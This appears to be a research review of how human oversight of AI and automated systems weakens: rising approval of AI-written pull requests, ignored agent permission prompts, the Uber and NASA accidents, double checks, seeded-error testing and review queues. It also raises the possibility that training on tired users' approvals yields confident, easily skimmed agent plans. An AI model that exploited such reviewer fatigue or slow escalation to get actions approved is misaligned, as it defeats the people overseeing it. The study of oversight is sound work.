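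Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Yu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each reviewer's record and found that approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This smaller increase better reflects how much a typical reviewer changed. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same. Even in the last tenth, about half of the reviews ended in neither an approval nor a request for changes, so reviewers were not approving everything.

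Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments attached to specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's record to 0.79 in the last tenth, and the number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of the record to 13.5 hours in the second. That wait includes time in the queue, so it does not measure how long reviewers spent reading.

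### Habituation, justified trust or too much work?

Rising approval could mean that reviewers were getting careless, that they had learned the agents were reliable, or that they had too much to review. The longer waits suggest a growing backlog. But reviewers whose waits grew more did not become significantly more approving.

Approval of AI-written code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests that Yu and colleagues collected from the same projects, approval fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers short of time would presumably have hurried through human-written code too, so this is good evidence against a general loss of standards. However, developers may have increasingly given the easy jobs to agents, which would have made the pull requests they wrote themselves harder on average. The median size of the AI-written changes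 stayed about the same, but size is a rough guide to difficulty.

Justified trust is harder to rule out. All four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. A reviewer's approvals did track her accumulated experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence against reviewers simply responding to better code. But someone who reviews 50 good pull requests has also gathered evidence that the agent is reliable, so justified trust would grow with experience too.

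Yu and colleagues rely more on the drop in comments. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply, so the drop suggests habituation. This argument is not convincing, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and people with good reason to trust a source normally check it less.

It can even be sensible to skip a check that would sometimes catch a disaster. For a permission prompt:

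value of reading a prompt = chance that the command is dangerous × chance that reading catches it × loss avoided

Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, careful reading catches 90% of those, and approving one loses 16 hours of work. Reading an approval prompt then saves about 5 seconds on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes 10. If the command could wipe a live database and lose 1,000 hours of work, reading saves more than 5 minutes. A user whose trust is justified would skim most prompts but stop at one that could delete a live database, while a habituated user would skim that one too. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which looks like habituation, but they also had little to gain from reading because none of their own files were at risk.

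In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes introduced a hidden defect and sometimes failed visibly. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they had checked enough, which makes it hard to rely on users' own judgement that their trust is justified. However, some participants may have lacked the skill to find the defects no matter how hard they looked.

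Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A visible mistake can evidently renew someone's attention, but a more reliable system makes fewer of them. Renewed attention doesn't guarantee better judgment, as the bail judges' reaction to serious crimes showed.

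All three explanations probably contribute to the pull-request figures. To separate their effects, someone would have to plant equally difficult defects in the pull requests a reviewer checks over time and see whether she catches fewer of the later ones.

### Skills that people stop using

Reviewers can forget how to do the work they check, and rest doesn't fix this as it does tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice, yet she must still take over in the rare and difficult cases that the machine cannot handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way with AI agents.

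In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything. People who start a job after the software arrives may never learn the relevant skills. New hotline staff in Allegheny, for example, may find it harder than their predecessors did to notice when a score looks wrong.

The evidence about AI agents is still mostly self-reports and results from other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference is a good reason to think agents are harder to oversee, but it does not show that people can't learn to oversee them.

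Careless approvals could also affect the agents. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, so if tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training may produce more plans of that kind. Users would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility; they have not observed it.

### Practical drift and the Uber crash

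Whole organisations can become less careful too, even when their written rules stay the same. In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident partly to practical drift, his term for "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

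*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes Snook's model. An organisation writes its rules for the worst case, so on ordinary days many of the steps seem unnecessary. Each team begins to leave out the steps it doesn't need. Nothing goes wrong, and the shorter routine becomes normal. Then a rare emergency makes the teams depend on one another. Each assumes that the others still follow the written rules, although it has stopped following them itself.

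Bisbey points out that researchers have studied drift only by looking back from accidents, so they know little about how often organisations drift without harm or drop rules that were useless.

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car shows how a deliberate cut and a neglected routine can both weaken a human check. In March 2018, an Uber car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking, partly to give the human operator time to take over.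 The car did not alert the operator when that second began.

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force.

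Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made logging easier, so that it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this change removed a second observer and a reminder to stay alert, and gave the remaining operator more to do. Nobody can know whether a second person would have prevented this crash, but the operator would have found it much harder to watch a video with a colleague in the passenger seat.

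Removing the second operator was a management decision rather than drift, but Uber's use of its camera footage is closer to what Snook describes. Every car had a camera facing the operator, and Uber said that managers checked the recordings at random. But it couldn't document how often, because it kept records only when they found an infraction. It also acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction, so what it described as random checking had become largely ad hoc.

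Managers did find problems when they looked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. If she had driven that way on other days, even an occasional random check could have revealed it.

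The NTSB called the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. But the operator was streaming a video, which was a deliberate breach of the rules, and a single case cannot show how much of her distraction was due to repetition. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

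### Formal reviews erode too

Uber's spot checks had little structure to begin with. NASA had a very thorough formal review before each space shuttle launch, but still approved flights with the defects that destroyed Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the first accident and worked on the investigation of the second, explains how this happened in *System Effects*.

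In Challenger's case the defect was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. In Columbia's it was foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle. NASA had seen both problems on earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the shuttle safe to fly, and it came back. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant for the O-rings, and the repeated fixes seemed to work. Engineers came to expect damage that had once been a warning. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

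In practical drift, people depart from the written procedure. NASA staff largely followed theirs, but their idea of acceptable damage changed, and the procedure set no fixed standard for it. Following the rules made matters worse in one respect, because staff believed that by obeying all of them they had done everything possible for safety.

The Flight Readiness Review had four levels and was open and adversarial, with participants expected to challenge one another's risk assessments. But the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information and analysis. Once the engineers concluded that the damage was acceptable, each level based its judgment on that conclusion, and the review "ratified" the decision to keep flying. Another level would not have helped much if it relied on the same analysis.

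NASA's safety staff were poorly placed to object. The agency had cut their numbers and shifted oversight work to contractors, which weakened its own expertise. The safety staff also depended on the rest of the agency for money and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it inspected only infrequently.

Structured review at least left a record. Investigators could trace years of decisions about the O-rings and the foam, just as Yu and colleagues could trace reviewers' approvals on GitHub. Uber's managers kept no record of uneventful spot checks, so the NTSB could not establish how often anyone had checked. But a record helps only if someone uses it to compare the current standard with the original one.

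After Challenger, NASA tightened its procedures. It began recording all anomalies to track them over time, let engineers take part at every level of the launch review, and had astronauts sign the final authorisation. The commission investigating the accident had also called for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety teams at its space centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

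Some of the other improvements were later undone. Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much of this was due to people forgetting the lessons of the Challenger accident, since budget decisions by the White House and Congress also undermined the changes. Investigators found few differences between the organisational causes of the Columbia accident and those of Challenger 17 years earlier.

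## Which parts of a structured review help people catch errors?

NASA's launch review had most of the features of a structured review and still let two fatal defects through. Some of these features may help people catch errors much more than others. Psychologists have tested several of them one at a time, mostly in laboratories and often with students, by adding a feature to a checking task and counting the errors people catch.

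### A second pair of eyes

The case for a four-eyes check rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose each of two reviewers recognises 70% of errors, and one reviewer's misses have no connection with the other's. The second reviewer then finds 70% of the errors that the first one missed:

joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.7) = 91%

Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that a third independent reviewer would raise the rate to 97.3%. These figures assume that one reviewer's objection is enough to correct the error. Four-eyes rules differ on this point, which matters a great deal. The table below also assumes that each reviewer objects to 5% of correct decisions, an invented figure.

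| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 91% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 49% | 0.25% |

If two people must sign before a payment goes out, either can stop it, so the second row applies. If a worker needs a supervisor's consent to override the machine, as hotline staff in Allegheny County did for mandatory calls, the third row applies. That rule prevents some mistaken overrides of correct outputs, but it lets more errors through than a single reviewer would.

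Real reviewers are rarely independent. They may rely on the same faulty analysis, as NASA's did, and they may also try less hard because someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested for social loafing in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of the participants' three tasks was to check an automated controller against the raw data, which they had 144 chances to do. Some did this alone, while others believed a partner at the next desk was checking the same controller.

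People working alone made an average of 112 full checks, and people with a partner made 85 each. Between them, partners checked an average of 125 different cases, or 87% of the total, compared with 78% for one person working alone. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance in a sample this size. People working alone also checked slightly more often as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. The controller never failed, so the experiment measured how diligently people checked, not whether they caught failures.

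*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) compared people who monitored automation alone with people who shared the task with a partner. When partners expected only the team's result to count, they individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment monitored about as well as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

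Loafing on this scale would not normally cancel out the second person's contribution. Someone who catches 70% of failures alone would catch 52.5% if loafing cut their catches by a quarter, and two such people would together catch 77% if their misses were independent. The pair would do worse than one person working alone only if that person caught more than about 89%. So perhaps the people working alone were very good, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to show a modest gain.

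In many double checks, one person checks after the other, as when a second nurse recalculates a dose, and the second person may see the first person's conclusion. Cymek and Manzey compared versions with and without the first checker's verdict visible in two further experiments with the simulated plant, which Cymek summarises. Neither first nor second checkers loafed when the verdicts were hidden. When second checkers could see the verdicts and the first checker was highly reliable, they checked much less and found fewer defects. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions.

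Cymek's 2024 experiments used a single task modelled on breast-cancer screening, in which people searched grainy images for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets and pairs found 70.9%. Two independent people as good as the lone inspectors would be expected to find about 64%, so the pairs did at least as well as expected. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

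In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the marks. They spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs again beat people working alone. Double checks did better here than in the 2018 experiments, perhaps because participants had only one job to do. They may help less in a hospital where staff fit them around other duties.

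Anyone reviewing a machine's output is a second checker who can see the first verdict and knows that it is nearly always right. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received images that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot marked about 95% of defects but missed five near the end. Students given the robot's marks found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

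The robot's partners had still uncovered almost all of each board and taken their time. They seem to have looked without paying full attention. A supervisor who tracked response times, as Singapore's IMDA suggests, would probably not have noticed the difference.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If seeing the machine's answer first weakens a reviewer's check, an organisation could hide that answer until the reviewer has made her own judgement. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it in a randomised trial with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other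 half answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own.

The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, and then made its accuracy fall. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave the physicians another clue that something was wrong.

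The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not bring the expected benefit overall. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%. That gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

The group that judged first often knew the right answer at first. Their initial classifications stayed about equally accurate throughout, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the final ones, because physicians gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers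 asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

A decision log could put those first judgements to better use. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time unaided and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. With only two possible answers, a physician and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = 0.75 × AI's accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − AI's accuracy)

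The physicians and the AI would agree on 70% of cases when the AI was 90% accurate, 55% when it was 60% accurate and 25% when it was always wrong. A hospital that tracked agreement weekly could notice the decline even if no physician did. The figures alone would not show whether the AI or the physicians had got worse, but they would give the hospital a reason to investigate. The trial did not test this kind of tracking, and most real faults would be subtler than a collapse in accuracy within 40 cases. The hospital could also send each disagreement to a second physician, so that the first could not quietly adopt the AI's answer.

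### Answering for one's own decisions

The effect of individual feedback in Cymek's 2018 experiments suggests that people check more carefully when they expect someone to look at their individual results. Earlier researchers had tried accountability as a remedy for automation bias. This bias can cause omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

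In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka shows how often people can miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and follow wrong instructions that it gives. Eighty students carried out simulated flight tasks, and half of the students had an automated aid. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges and other instruments were always right. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed an average of 2.4, while students without an aid missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 out of six wrong instructions that their instruments contradicted. Even so, they did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without an aid.

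In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people in a simulated cockpit showed less automation bias if they considered themselves accountable for their accuracy or performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified combatants with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

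When researchers held professional pilots accountable in simulated flights with automated cockpits, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and these pilots may simply be more careful people. Professional pilots already answer for their mistakes at work, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. If so, accountability could still help people who have had none, such as casual users of an AI agent.

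When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. That is a problem for any decision log that relies on reviewers' own accounts, because an honest reviewer may write down evidence she never saw. Automatically recording which files she opened would help check her explanation, although the circuit-board experiment suggests that people can open everything and still miss things.

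### Making corrections harder

A review form can discourage people from reporting errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. To reject a figure, half of the workers only had to click, while the other half also had to type in the correct value.

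Workers who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures. They also left more of the correct figures alone, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for workers' characteristics and the time they took. Whether the extra step is harmful therefore depends on which kind of mistake is worse. For a lender, typing would be a bad requirement if wrongly refusing someone cost more than wrongly reversing a refusal.

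Organisations often require this extra work only from people who disagree with the machine. IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before either approving or rejecting. This would make the work more even, but Beck and colleagues did not test it, and reviewers might paste the same sentence into every approval.

A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, so an early run of mistakes did not make people more careful. But among the workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so making a workforce more sceptical might not have the same effect.

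Every screen in the experiment also showed written rules for deciding whether a figure was correct, but having the rules on screen was clearly no substitute for understanding them. Workers caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules themselves, for instance by not covering the whole company. In one table, a correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. No group worked without the rules, so the experiment did not measure how much they helped.

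### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. An organisation reviewing real cases usually doesn't, so it needs seeded errors to measure what share of errors reviewers recognise. Seeded errors can't show how many errors never reach a reviewer.

A small test gives only a rough estimate. Suppose the lender's reviewers catch 30 out of 50 seeded errors, or 60%:

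standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the 60% catch rate runs from about 46% to 74%. The lender's earlier estimate of 20 wrong refusals per 1,000 relied on that rate, so the true figure could be anywhere from 16 to 26, even before allowing for chance in the sample of real files. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many seeded errors. Even if reviewers caught all 50 seeded errors, they might still be missing up to about 6% of errors.

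Airports have the most experience with this method. Their X-ray systems use threat image projection, which superimposes stored images of guns, knives or bombs on pictures of real bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. A lender would likewise have to withdraw its seeded refusals before sending any letters.

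Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them.

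The standard formula for predicting reliability fitted the airport's data well. By that formula, a test with 50 images would have a reliability of only about 0.54. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images, and reaching 0.9 would take nearly 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. A manager should therefore not discipline a reviewer over a 50-case test.

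An airport can collect these numbers because its screeners see so many bags. A loan reviewer who reads 20 files a day, 3% of them with a seeded error, would need about 167 working days to see 100 seeded errors. Most organisations could measure a team's catch rate but not each person's. Anthropic's experiment had the same limit because each of its 1,053 testers received only one planted command.

In almost 1,200 covert tests, screeners' scores on projected images also predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them. This is the best evidence that seeded errors measure the ability to catch real ones. Earlier evidence was less clear. A 2017 study cited by Buser and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

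Seeded errors have to look like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate projected images, and about a third contained visible flaws or looked unrealistic. If such flaws make seeded errors easier to spot, the measured catch rate will be too high. Organisations also tend to seed the kinds of error they already know about, which would not have included the query that returned zeros in Allegheny.

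The airport's system recorded only hits and misses. To measure false alarms as well, an organisation has to include cases it knows to be correct.

Seeding may also make people better at the job. Searchers tend to miss things they rarely find, and projected threats make finds more common. The system at this airport aimed to put a threat in 2.9% of bags, far more often than real bombs or guns turn up. Screeners also learn at once whether they were right, which bail judges seldom do. But if seeding keeps reviewers alert, the catch rate measured with seeding will be higher than the rate without it, so an organisation that tests its staff for a month and then stops cannot assume the result still holds.

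### Rotating reviewers

Screeners at the airport changed position about every 20 minutes, and EU rules allow them to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a checkpoint study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate first dropped by 2% and then fell faster and faster.

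People who speed up during a review do not always miss more errors. In Cymek's blinded experiment, which took about an hour, people spent 8.8 seconds on each image in the first quarter and 6.9 seconds in the last, but they did not find significantly fewer targets. A 20-minute limit seems a reasonable precaution for demanding visual work but would be hard to justify for reading loan files.

Short breaks are also unlikely to stop the slow rise in approval that Yu and colleagues observed on GitHub over months. Moving reviewers to other work for longer might help, but the lender would lose the loan officer who had learned which self-employed applicants the system misreads.

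### Laux's principles of institutionalised distrust

These experiments add a feature to one person's or one pair's task. Laux's earlier work on first- and second-degree oversight also considered the institutions around the reviewer. Democracies earn trust partly by distrusting officials, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux proposed treating the people who oversee AI in the same way, on the assumption that they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He set out six principles, mainly for public bodies:

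| Principle | What it asks for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons for using the system, and proof that its overseers can do the job | Seeded errors can supply proof, but the requirement itself seems untested |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of outside auditors, so that they don't depend on repeat business | Apparently untested; screeners rotate for a different reason |
| Collective decisions | More than one person decides | Tested in four-eyes experiments, with mixed results |
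| Limited competence of institutions | Separate overseers with limited powers who can check one another | Apparently untested |
| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, complaints and possibly liability for overseers | Experiments have tested individual accountability, with mixed results, but not appeals or liability |
| Transparency | Public information about how oversight works and how well | Apparently untested |

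NASA's financially dependent safety teams were weak, which offers some support for keeping overseers separate. But investigators studied that case because it ended in disaster, and nobody knows how many dependent safety teams do their work well.

Laux thinks two people are almost always too few for a collective decision to be wiser than an individual one, and would add a third. Cymek's pairs did well in the image search because a target is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But if two reviewers disagree about whether an applicant can repay a loan, neither can point to the answer, and a third could break the tie. With the same invented figures as before, a majority vote of three independent reviewers would catch 78% of errors and overturn only 0.7% of correct decisions. Both figures are better than for one reviewer, but the vote takes up to three times as much work.

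The principles can also conflict. Laux acknowledges that rotating auditors may prevent them from building the expertise that the principle of justification requires. He expects all six principles to improve incentives, but is less sure how they would affect competence.

### Comparing whole arrangements

Research on job interviews offers indirect evidence about the effect of structure as a whole. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression, while in a structured one, the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a set scale. A 2022 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Paul Sackett estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

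A structured interview gives the interviewer criteria and comparable evidence, so she is less likely to be swayed by uninformative details, which misled the weaker bail judges. But she assesses each candidate from scratch rather than checking a machine's answer that is nearly always right, so the comparison provides no evidence about automation bias or staying alert for rare errors. She also meets every candidate, whereas the loan officer did better than the random sample by choosing which files to open. Interviews are therefore better evidence for giving reviewers criteria than for telling them which cases to check.

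No published trial seems to have compared ad hoc and structured oversight of the same system. The experiment on permission policies compared several ways of controlling an AI agent, but all of them had set triggers. Most of the other experiments added or removed one feature of a check that everyone had to carry out.

A lender could compare ad hoc checks with structured review by randomly dividing its refused loan applications into two groups. Loan officers would open whichever files they liked in one group and put the other through a structured review. Both groups would need the same number of staff hours, since otherwise the structured review might catch more errors only because staff spent longer on it. Independent assessors would then examine a random sample from each group, including files that nobody had opened, and count the wrong refusals that remained and the correct refusals that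 staff had reversed.

The hard part of a trial would be keeping the ad hoc check ad hoc, because officers who know they are in a trial have a reason to check that they would not normally have. The trial would also have to last for months, because officers' hunches come from experience with the system, and a short trial could end before they had learned where it goes wrong.

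## How much delay does human review add, and how many cases should reach a person?

The lender in the earlier example gives its reviewers 100 randomly chosen files a day, which at ten minutes a file is almost 17 hours of work. Two reviewers on eight-hour days can examine only 96, so the backlog grows by four files a day and reaches 200 after 50 working days. If the lender holds each refusal until someone has reviewed it, an applicant then waits more than two days for the review.

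Hiring a third reviewer would stop the backlog from growing, but cases can still wait a long time even when reviewers have enough time for all the work. Cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, so reviewers are idle at some times and fall behind at others, and they can't use the idle time to review cases that haven't arrived yet.

### Waiting and examining

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival:

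average time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

Time in the system includes the wait and the examination. The service rate is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour of continuous work. The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate below the service rate. It also assumes that examination times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones, and that the queue has run long enough for the average wait to stop changing.

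For a reviewer who can clear 10 cases an hour, the average examination takes 6 minutes:

| Arrivals per hour | Average time in the system | Of which waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 9 hours 54 minutes |

At 8 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle for an average of 12 minutes an hour. If a manager fills some of that time by raising arrivals to 9.5 an hour, she is idle for only 3 minutes, but cases take four times as long to come back on average, and one in 20 takes more than six hours. These are long-run figures. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the queue takes days to reach its average length, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would return cases faster than these figures suggest.

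Sharing a queue also reduces delay. If two reviewers each have their own stream of 9.5 cases an hour, a case takes an average of two hours, including the wait. If they draw from a single queue of 19 an hour, the average falls to just over one hour, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has cases waiting.

Uneven cases make waits longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that drops the assumption about examination times:

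average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average examination time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much examination times vary. c² is 0 if every case takes the same time and 1 if the times follow an exponential distribution. If 8 cases arrive an hour and each takes 6 minutes on average, the average wait is 12 minutes when c² is 0, 24 minutes when it is 1, and 48 minutes when it is 3.

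This matters for AI because software can make the typical case faster and a few cases much slower. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, people take an hour on average to do a task themselves. Checking an AI draft takes them half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that they miss and that creates extra work later. The average falls to 51 minutes, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without, so the longer wait cancels out the nine minutes saved on the task. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because a busier team gains more from any reduction in average time.

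Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how a sensible reviewer would respond to a long queue. She glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and examines it only if that chance exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of an hour of her time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

Time the reviewer spends on one case delays any others that are waiting, so the threshold rises with congestion. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, it goes from 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, because risky drafts take up time and lengthen the queue. The reviewer therefore lets more doubtful drafts through when there are more of them. She could be fully alert and making the best of too little time, even though an observer might call this habituation. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result mathematically and did not observe any reviewers, so it shows only that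 overload is a possible explanation for shallow reviews. If overload is the cause, giving her more time or fewer cases would help, and telling her to concentrate would achieve little.

### When an answer comes too late

How much a delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime. An audit of last month's refusals holds nobody up, but a gate makes people wait. If an action is already under way, the reviewer has to answer while someone can still undo it. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes a design for enforcing rules on AI agents as they run, calls this period the reversibility window. If the average wait is longer than the window, escalation is too slow to work, even though a human is in the loop.

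Besanson's example is an agent that issues purchase orders. The software holds any order of €50,000 or more for up to 10 minutes while a manager decides, and refuses it if nobody answers in time. Suppose one manager handles these orders and can clear 10 an hour. At 4 orders an hour, the simple formula gives an average time of 10 minutes, with about 37% of orders taking longer. The true share would be somewhat lower, because orders that time out leave the queue. Even with no queue, 19% would miss the deadline, since some examinations run longer than 10 minutes. An organisation that wants a human decision on nearly every order therefore needs an average time far below the 10-minute limit.

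If the wait is too long, Besanson recommends hiring more reviewers, changing the rule that triggers escalation, or blocking the action outright. He requires the system to refuse by default when nobody answers, because approval by default would remove the check whenever reviewers were busy. Refusal is reasonable for a purchase order, which the agent can submit again, but it is a worse default when doing nothing is dangerous, as when a hospital's software withholds an unconscious patient's record.

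### Can a reviewer see too many cases?

Apart from the delay, sending a reviewer more cases may make her worse at each of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this for a person who approves the actions of a coding agent. The simulated reviewer stops every dangerous action she sees until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, her reliability, meaning her chance of stopping a dangerous action, falls by 0.02 with each extra review until it reaches a floor of 0.2:

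reliability at review number n = 1 if n is at most C; otherwise 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops 80% of dangerous actions at her 35th review, 50% at her 50th and 20% from her 65th onwards.

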